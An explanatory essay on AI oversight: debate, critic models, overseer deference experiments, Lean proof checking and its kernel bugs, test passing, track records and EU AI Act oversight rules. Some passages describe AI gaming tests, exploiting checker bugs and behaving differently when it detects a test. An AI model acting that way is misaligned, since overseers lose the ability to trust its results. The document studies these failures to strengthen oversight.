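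**Debate**, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, sets two equally capable AI systems against each other in front of a less capable judge. Suppose one system tells the pottery owner that all her sales belong in the single return, and the other says that some belong in a German one. She can't settle that herself, but if the first system supports its answer by claiming that every pot left from Ireland, the second can point to the German warehouse, and she knows which system is right about that. A system rewarded for winning has an incentive to steer the argument towards something the judge can check, so the judge might reach correct verdicts on questions beyond their skill.

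AI debate relies on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. This may fail when a false claim takes one sentence and the refutation takes a page of tax law, or when the judge responds to something other than the substance of the arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical style can sway human judges of debates.

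### Advice from a model that is usually right

An overseer who believes that an AI system is usually right may look for reasons to agree with it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people cope with this tendency when they know little about the subject.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and could then change their answer. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers asked it directly, it was right on three of each person's four questions.

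People were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it. Someone who accepted the model's answer every time would have scored 75%. Participants ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong. Their overall score implies that they also ended up wrong in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model was right.

In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the chat. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by asking in different ways, or did both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that these methods would work on a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

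Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. They moved less towards the model's own answer than the other participants did, and they were right more often when that answer was wrong. They scored 73% overall, against 69% for the others, but their improvement over their first answers was not significantly larger, and they still did no better than the model alone.

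The second experiment gave people more time and internet access. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Specialists had confirmed that, whenever the model was wrong, at least one of its suggestions would probably lead a non-expert in the right direction. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without them 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

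These results make the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues look less encouraging. In that experiment, people working with a model beat both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy beats the model as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't require anyone to detect a mistake, and its advantage shrinks as models learn more.

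### Why a small change in accuracy can hide a large loss

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a much larger test on questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI. Raters had to decide, for example, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether a claim about another culture was true. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items. At least three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

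Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%, but they often erred on different items. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of items, and only the model on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. People's errors also overlapped less with Sonnet's than Gemini 3 Flash's errors did. On one group of household tasks, the committees correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the committees would have allowed. Ordinary people can evidently contribute here, although they are slightly less accurate.

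Shi and colleagues then gave raters two kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The answers came in random order, and raters could not see which one Sonnet preferred. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Committee accuracy | Unaided | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Unaided | Subtasks from Gemini |
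|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items the model got right | about 76% | about 84% | about 78% | about 89% |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed with help (top row), but committees with help corrected about two-fifths fewer of the model's mistakes (bottom row). This loss had little effect on overall accuracy because the model was right on nearly two-thirds of the items, where following it gives the correct answer. With the candidate answers, committees gained 7.3 points on the 65.3% of items the model got right, which added 4.8 points to the overall score. They lost 16.1 points on the other 34.7%, which subtracted 5.6, for a net fall of 0.8 points. With the subtasks, overall accuracy rose, so a company that measured only that would conclude that the help had worked.

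The bottom row matters most for oversight, because an overseer is there to catch the model's mistakes. Radiologists reading mammograms had also followed wrong suggestions, and Shi and colleagues designed their help to avoid this. They hid Sonnet's ranking of the candidates, but raters still did not weigh the candidates evenly. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. The reasons that led Sonnet to rank a candidate first may also have persuaded the raters.

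One of those questions concerned a short conversation in which an assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive, each in less than a minute. Sonnet's main argument was that the assistant had told the truth, since it hadn't been told the user's gender. Two of the three raters who saw this argument accepted it.

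The subtasks failed in a different way. On the questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own. In another case, raters had to choose the better of two replies to a worried user. Gemini asked which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and chose the same reply for both. All three aided raters agreed with it, but all three unaided raters had chosen the other reply, as had the original user. The subtasks only restated Gemini's preference in stages, though they looked like careful reasoning.

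The comparison between conditions is observational, because Shi and colleagues ran them as separate studies in July and August 2026 and their records do not show random assignment. The raters who had help may have differed from those without it. But weaker raters would probably have done worse on every kind of item. The raters with help did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, which is the pattern that deference would produce. The assistants also could not search the web, which made their help worse on some factual questions and probably explains some of a 26-point fall in accuracy on one set of them.

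*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study, found a milder version of this effect. People saw a model's two best answers to 122 questions on which the model was unsure. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant.

Shi and colleagues also had people and models answer separately, then chose between their answers, mostly by comparing their confidence. They tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points below that of people or models alone, whichever did better. There were errors that people could correct, but no method reliably identified them.

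### Debates in front of people who don't know the answer

Debate might do better, because the judge hears from a system whose job is to attack the wrong answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested it on 507 people without expertise in the subjects. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on each of ten scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned the flights and so held back an existing market, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided the idea was not viable.

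Each judge chose which of two statements they believed and said how confident they were. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three short turns, and chose again. Other judges instead had a consultancy session, in which a single copy of the model argued for one of the statements and answered their questions.

| | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
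|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate group began below the 50% that guessing between two statements would give, because existing beliefs misled the judges. The researchers first asked everyone about the topic in general, for example whether anyone had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. They kept roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs, and had written each false statement to fit the wrong belief. Judges who held the wrong belief chose the true statement only 20.0% of the time. The others chose it only 61.7% of the time, because the false statements were plausible even to them.

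The debates mostly helped the people who had been misled, whose accuracy rose to 44.4%. In the whole group, 19 people moved from the wrong statement to the right one and only 4 moved the other way, too large a difference to attribute to chance. However, 53 of the 92 people (57.6%) ended up choosing the right statement, and coin tossing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The debates clearly corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the results do not show that a single judge does much better than a guesser after a debate.

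In consultancy, 18 people switched from the right answer to the wrong one and 16 did the reverse. Average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than among people who read a debate. An overseer who questions a single persuasive adviser may therefore feel that they have checked the matter when they are no more likely to be right. Debate's advantage over consultancy is still uncertain, because the groups started from different scores and the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance with so few people.

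The best result, 65.3%, came from weighted voting. The researchers combined individual answers from people who had read the same debate into groups of three, without the people meeting, and gave more weight to those who were more confident. Voting helps because some individual mistakes cancel out. The weighting may have added nothing, since accuracy without it was 62.5%, a difference of two groups out of 72. Discussing a debate in a chat room after reading it didn't help either. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

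Among people who had read a debate, those whose confidence was 85 or more were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% overall. Only 27.6% of the judgements were that confident, so an organisation that relied on them would need someone else to decide the remaining cases.

The questions were short and factual, and the researchers wrote the statements themselves without having specialists verify them. Judging a tax return or a research paper takes longer, and there may be no pair of opposing statements to choose between until someone notices that a point is in dispute.

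### Why weaker AI judges gained little

People are slow and expensive judges, so developers would like to replace them with a cheaper AI model. Carro and colleagues showed their debates to several models. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest, fell from 72% to 48%.

The most likely explanation for the larger models' results is that they already knew the answers. Debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and these models had probably met the facts in training. Carro and colleagues tried to make them more like the human judges by instructing them to hold a false general belief. But a model following such an instruction is playing a role, and may keep playing it whatever it reads. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13% to 8% correct under these instructions. Small models may instead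 be too weak to weigh the arguments at all. The researchers treat this explanation as tentative because they did not directly vary the gap between debaters and judges.

Adding more AI judges did not fix this. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of the same model discussed a debate, minority judges with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often (26%) than those with the wrong one (18%). On panels of different models, minority judges with the wrong answer switched more often.

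Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which a weak AI judge does benefit from this kind of help. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic model agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike the debaters in Carro's experiment, the models never had to defend an answer they would not have chosen, and the judge could see the whole problem. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the judge received arguments only from the model that had proposed the solution.

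In three of the five pairs of strong and weak models tested, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Being better at solving the problem was not enough. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but this explanation fits what the judges did.

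For one of the unsuccessful pairs, the researchers examined correct verdicts that the judge had reached with and without a critic. Without a critic, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of them. With a critic, it had done so in only 16% to 31%, and it cited the critic's opinion as evidence instead of testing the solution. The raters in Shi's experiment may have done something similar when they saw the model's candidate answers.

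When the critic did help, most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions, which is what an overseer needs. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and reading the rebuttals as well left the verdict unchanged 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, a second consultant arguing for its own answer helped less than the critic, so extra computing power alone does not explain the gain. An overseer with limited resources could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the debate. But a judge can test a program or a puzzle solution, and Elasky and colleagues don't claim that the result extends to research proposals or essays.

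### When help is better than deference

The earlier calculation for an overseer's veto also applies to overseers working outside their field. Recchia's participants overruled 72 wrong answers and about 100 right ones. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one were equally harmful, they would have done better to accept everything. Their vetoes help overall only if accepting a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In medicine or security it often does far more, so their vetoes could be worth having, even though the model was right more often than they were.

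If the model were right 95% of the time, people who overruled it at the same rates would reject about 170 right answers for every 19 wrong ones. Overruling it would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

The same reasoning applies to the help that Shi and colleagues tested, because it reduced false alarms as well as hits. The subtasks roughly halved the share of right answers that committees rejected. Committees without subtasks were still better if accepting a wrong answer was more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one. The candidate answers were worse than no help even when both mistakes were equally bad. An organisation that wants to know whether its assistant helps overseers should therefore measure their accuracy separately on cases the AI got wrong.

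The form of the help also affects how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. An explanation gives people a reason to agree, whereas evidence lets them draw their own conclusion, provided they can understand it. Shi and colleagues recommend more work on this kind of help and on asking overseers for their own answer before they see any advice, but they tested neither.

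Help is also more useful when the overseer knows something that the AI does not, or can do a check that settles the question. The pottery owner has both advantages if a critic tells her that the draft ignores the warehouse and shows her the sentence in the official guidance about goods sent from stock held abroad. If the critic says only that the return is wrong, she has two conflicting opinions and no way to choose between them. If two systems disagree about how to interpret that sentence, a debate might leave her more confident but no more likely to be right. She would do better to send the transcript to her accountant, who could start from the disputed point instead of reading the whole return.

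## Checks that do not depend on the overseer's skill

Critics and debates help overseers decide what to believe, but overseers still have to judge for themselves. For some work, a check can replace that judgment. A program can confirm that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps, and a clinical trial can show that a drug works even if nobody understands why. Someone still has to choose what to check, and a poor choice makes the result less useful.

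### How a proof checker works

Lean is a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formally written proof. Mathematicians first write the statement they want to prove, such as "if *a* and *b* are even whole numbers, then *a* + *b* is even", in Lean's exact language. Somebody then supplies a proof. Because *a* and *b* are even, they equal 2*m* and 2*n* for some whole numbers *m* and *n*, so their sum is 2(*m* + *n*), which is even. Lean breaks the proof into tiny steps, and a comparatively small program at its centre, the kernel, checks each one against fixed logical rules. If any step does not follow, the kernel rejects the proof.

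Lean's kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so it is useful to an overseer who could not have found the proof and cannot follow it. The overseer can leave the steps to the kernel and read only the statement, which may be a few lines long even if the proof is millions of lines long. Lean can also list any assumptions the proof adds and any use of "sorry", the word that marks a skipped step, and the overseer should confirm that there are none.

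Writing proofs this way used to be too laborious for most research. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) quotes a 2005 estimate that one page of an undergraduate textbook took a week. If a page of research is 20 times harder, the 166-page paper in which OpenAI solved a famous problem about fluids would have taken about 130,000 hours to write this way, but OpenAI's model did it in 17 hours.

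### Proofs that almost nobody understands

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers that its models had written. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe no fast method can do it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), published the next day, reported that apparently no human yet understood almost any of the new proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years working towards a proof of the conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness". But the paper came with a version of the proof that the software Lean had checked, so mathematicians had strong evidence that the conjecture was true before they could explain why.

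The gap between checking a proof and understanding it is even wider for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In November, Levent Alpöge used an internal Anthropic model to prove a generalised version of it in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading the proof at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. Tao (2026) noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof existed only in Lean and that mathematicians were starting to extract its strategy.

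Proofs checked in Lean have a good record so far. OpenAI has retracted three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code. Aaronson (2026) wrote in November, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several without one had failed.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but objects in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He does not consider that he knows a result until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. This matters to mathematicians, who want to understand why a theorem is true. An overseer who can't follow the proof has to rely on some authority anyway, and Lean's kernel has an advantage over a human expert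 because anyone with a big enough computer can rerun it on the same file.

Checking a formal proof may require a very powerful computer. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the work until Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

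### Proving the wrong statement

Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) is a guide to what people should ask before they trust an AI-written Lean proof. The first question is whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Buzzard gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. This looks right to a casual reader, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

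That mistake would soon come to light, because nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) includes a deliberate example. The Goldbach conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The paper's version required, in effect, that the sum of the two primes minus the target equal zero. For natural numbers, Lean rounds negative results up to zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 equals zero, and the primes 3 and 3 meet the condition for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, which was valid but did not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

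AI companies' published work shows the same gap without any intent to mislead. Buzzard estimates that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code have code that never states the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

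Reading the statement can also be a large job. In October, Axiom Math published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that the proof went through, presumably because most errors in them would have made the theorem false. An overseer without training in algebra could not check these definitions.

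### The force in the Navier–Stokes problem

A formal statement can match the official problem and still miss what people wanted to know. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth flow can blow up. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the fluid in the proof starts at rest and a smooth outside force drives it.

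The official problem has four versions, and one of them, option C, allows such a force and counts as a solution. Most experts were interested in a fluid that blows up on its own. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the force in the proof is unlike anything in nature, and that three other mathematicians soon proved the method cannot work without it. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but the main problem was not.

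A check in Lean could not have led to this objection, because the proof and the statement were both correct. The loophole was in the wording of the problem, which the mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000. A reader could have found the force in the statement without following the proof, but would have needed to know that the force mattered. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with AI, proved that a fluid can blow up with no outside force, and this proof also has a Lean version.

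### What the written argument may still get wrong

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof both as a paper for people and as Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show why the code may be valid even if the argument in the paper is wrong. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². Asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot instead used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the corrected proof.

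Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. For example, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean theorem is weaker. They say that the Lean code does not show the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong. An engineer who only needs the final theorem can ignore the difference, but someone who wants to reuse an intermediate step from the paper needs a specialist to check it.

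### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it exploited a missing check in Lean's proof-checking kernel. It also passed nanoda, an independently written checker, because the version in use happened to have a different bug that also let the proof through. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug.

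Checking a proof with a second program is meant to catch this kind of error, but Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which a second checker caught an error the first one missed. De Moura, who created Lean, is more hopeful because fooling both programs took two separate bugs. In October he announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean would come with four additional kernels. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent, which should rule out programming mistakes in that kernel. The software that runs it could still have bugs, so the developers also made a version in another programming language.

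An honest mathematician is unlikely to stumble on a flaw like the Collatz one, but an AI system that had learned to get proofs accepted by any means might look for one. Aaronson thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly find one until the remaining problems are fixed. An overseer should therefore recheck an important proof with several up-to-date kernels, which takes computing time but no mathematical skill.

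### Proofs about software

Proof checkers can also verify programs. Cook suggests proving that a set of security rules achieves its purpose, or that an automated contract limits what one side can owe. He expects such problems to be easier than research mathematics. The rowing club's secretary, for example, might want a proof that nobody can see a member's phone number without logging in.

Someone has to write down what the program should do, and a small omission can let a wrong program pass. If a programmer asks only for a proof that a sorting program always returns its list in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list is in order. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the items that went in. For a club's booking site, it would have to define who counts as logged in. A proof about the website's code would not cover a spreadsheet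 of phone numbers that the club's treasurer leaves in a shared folder.

### Programs that pass their tests

Most software comes with automatic tests instead of proofs. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. It covers only that input, so a program that always prints "1, 2, 3" will pass a sorting test with the input 3, 1, 2.

Relins and Birks cite METR's *Research Update* (2025) to support their point that AI-written code can pass its tests and still be unfit for use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored the agent's code with tests that the agent could not see, written by the projects' developers. The code passed in 38% of runs. METR's researchers then read the code from 15 runs and judged that none of it was ready to use.

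Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so they provide limited evidence about code that passes. All four lacked adequate tests for the new code, three had poor or missing documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that fixing them would take an average of 26 minutes each, while the original tasks had taken people about 1.3 hours.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger study with better judges. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted, so some of their rejections were a matter of taste. After adjusting for this, METR concluded that the projects would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some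 rejections were about style, but others were for code that did not fix the problem or broke something else. The newest model tested dates from 2025, and each model had only one attempt, so current agents that can respond to feedback would probably do better.

Large projects set high standards, and a rowing club may not care about documentation until someone has to change its website. But the club does care whether the website works, and its secretary could not have learned from passed tests which changes broke something. She needs to know who chose the tests and what they left out. The results may be even less informative if the agent knows which tests it has to pass. For example, the models that Wen and colleagues trained learned to write programs that passed the simplest tests.

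### Measuring what happens

People can also ignore how the AI reached its answer and measure the effect of using it. Medicine has long judged treatments this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain.

The same approach works for a drug that AI designed. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial that *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, doctors in China gave 71 patients either one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither the doctors nor the patients knew who was getting which. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by about 98 millilitres on average at the highest daily dose and fell by about 20 on the placebo. The groups had fewer than 20 people each, so larger trials have to confirm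 the benefit. But nobody had to judge whether the AI had good reasons for choosing the molecule, and a chemist's doubts about the design would not have changed the measurements.

The people running a trial do have to judge which outcome matters. In the 1980s, American doctors often gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers counted deaths in a trial, more patients had died on the drugs than on the placebo. Lung capacity is a reasonable stand-in for the health of someone with scarred lungs, but patients mainly want to live longer and breathe more easily.

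Trials also expose people to harm, so they suit only errors that participants can survive or researchers can limit. This is why drug developers start with animals and small doses, and why nobody should use a trial to test whether an AI system can run a nuclear reactor.

### How long a clean record has to be

An overseer may be less interested in an average effect than in how often the AI fails badly. Suppose it has done a task *n* times without failing. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

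*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that would produce it 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives

*p ≈ 3 / n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

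| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A month of good work by an AI agent is weak evidence against rare failures. If each trial takes an accountant an hour to check, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 would take one accountant about 15 years, provided none of the trials fails. With one failure in *n* trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the testers would need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000.

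The pottery owner files only a few returns a year, so she will never build up such a record herself, but the company that sells her the agent could. If it had accountants check 300 of the agent's returns for small businesses that keep stock abroad, and they found no errors, she could be fairly confident that the agent gets fewer than 1 in 100 of these returns wrong. She would not need to know any tax law, only that the 300 businesses were like hers. Perfect returns for shops with no foreign warehouse would not show whether the agent handles her German sales correctly.

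### What breaks a track record

**Changed conditions** are the most common problem. The rule of three assumes that future cases resemble past ones, but tax law changes, and so do AI systems such as Waymo's cars. Relins and Birks see a further difficulty with general-purpose AI. Results for a face-matching program carry over from one police force to another because its task stays the same, but a chatbot may both draft letters and assess burglary cases, and its success with letters is poor evidence of how well it assesses burglaries.

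Undetected errors make a record look better than it is. The eye-screening system wrongly cleared 25 people, and nobody would have known if specialists had not graded a second set of images. A count of failures is useful only if someone looks for them, preferably by checking a random sample of cases that seemed to go well.

**One-off decisions** have no record to consult. A council deciding whether to build a care home beside a river can check how often the AI's flood estimates for other sites proved right, but severe floods are rare, so the answer may take decades. The first release of an AI system more powerful than any before it may have no comparable cases at all.

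Behaving differently under test is the hardest problem to allow for, because more testing does not help. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test. The cars passed in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had found the discrepancy by attaching measuring equipment to cars and driving them. No one has to program an AI system to do this if it can tell a test from real use, as the model in Bowkis and colleagues' example could when it came across a file called "scheming_test.py". Checking a random sample of the system's real work is the closest equivalent to measuring cars on the road, but it still misses a system that misbehaves only in rare situations, such as when a great deal is at stake.

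### Which tasks have which checks

| Task | Proof | Automatic tests | Measured outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Writing a short program with an exact purpose | Yes, if someone states the purpose fully | Yes | Yes |
| Building a booking website | For a few properties, such as who can see what | For whatever someone thought to test | Failed bookings show up, but data leaks may not |
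| Designing a drug | No | Laboratory tests, which predict the effect on people poorly | Yes, in trials that take years |
| Screening photographs for eye disease | No | Yes, on images that specialists have graded | Yes, if someone follows up the patients |
| Forecasting events | No | On past questions, if the AI has not seen the answers | Yes, after the event |
| Preparing a tax return | Only that a program applied the rules as written | On returns that accountants have prepared | An audit, which may never come |
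| Summarising witness statements | No | That the cited pages exist | Rarely |
| Judging whether a new AI system is safe | Not in general | For dangers that people already know about | Possibly too late |

The checks get weaker towards the bottom of the table, mostly because correct answers get harder to define. Relins and Birks point out that when an AI system writes an argument or an assessment, there are countless acceptable ways to express the same fact, and the reasoning can be bad even when the facts are correct. No test covers all of that, because people have not agreed on what a good assessment contains.

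For work like this, an organisation can still use expert judgement to build a track record for the AI. A police force could have detectives read every witness statement in 300 randomly chosen cases and count how often the AI's summary left out something important. Other officers could then rely on the result without reading the statements. The count would miss any important omission that the detectives all failed to notice, and if they disagreed about what was important, it would measure their opinions rather than the AI's mistakes.

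## What oversight rules require of the overseer

The law may require a police force to name an overseer for an AI system that summarises witness statements, even if the system has been tested. Lawmakers often want a person in charge when AI can seriously affect people's lives. But they have to decide what that person must be able to do, including whether the person must be able to judge the AI's work.

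### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest oversight rules to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. They do not include an agent that prepares a pottery business's tax return.

Article 14 covers providers, the companies that develop these systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

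- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or press a stop button that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state"

This list covers noticing problems and stopping the system, but not taking over its task. The provider must build in a safe state, much like SAE's minimal risk condition, so the overseer doesn't need to be able to do the task. The tool-hire firm's first migration plan had no safe state halfway through.

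The list includes little about judging whether an AI's output is correct. A loan officer might see that an AI system gives an applicant an 8% chance of default. She knows that this means about 8 in 100 similar applicants would fail to repay, and she is free to ignore it. She could have all five abilities and still be unable to tell whether the figure is wrong for this applicant.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

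The article does not specify what the competence is necessary for. The German engineering association VDE interprets the requirement using Article 4 on AI literacy. On that reading, a hospital could appoint someone who understands AI systems but has no medical training. A stricter reading is also plausible, because an overseer may need medical knowledge to interpret a diagnostic system's output. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that firms often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. Such a chart can show who has authority, but it does not show whether that person can recognise a mistake.

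### The two-person check

The AI Act has stricter rules for remote biometric identification, such as using a camera to match a passer-by's face to a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

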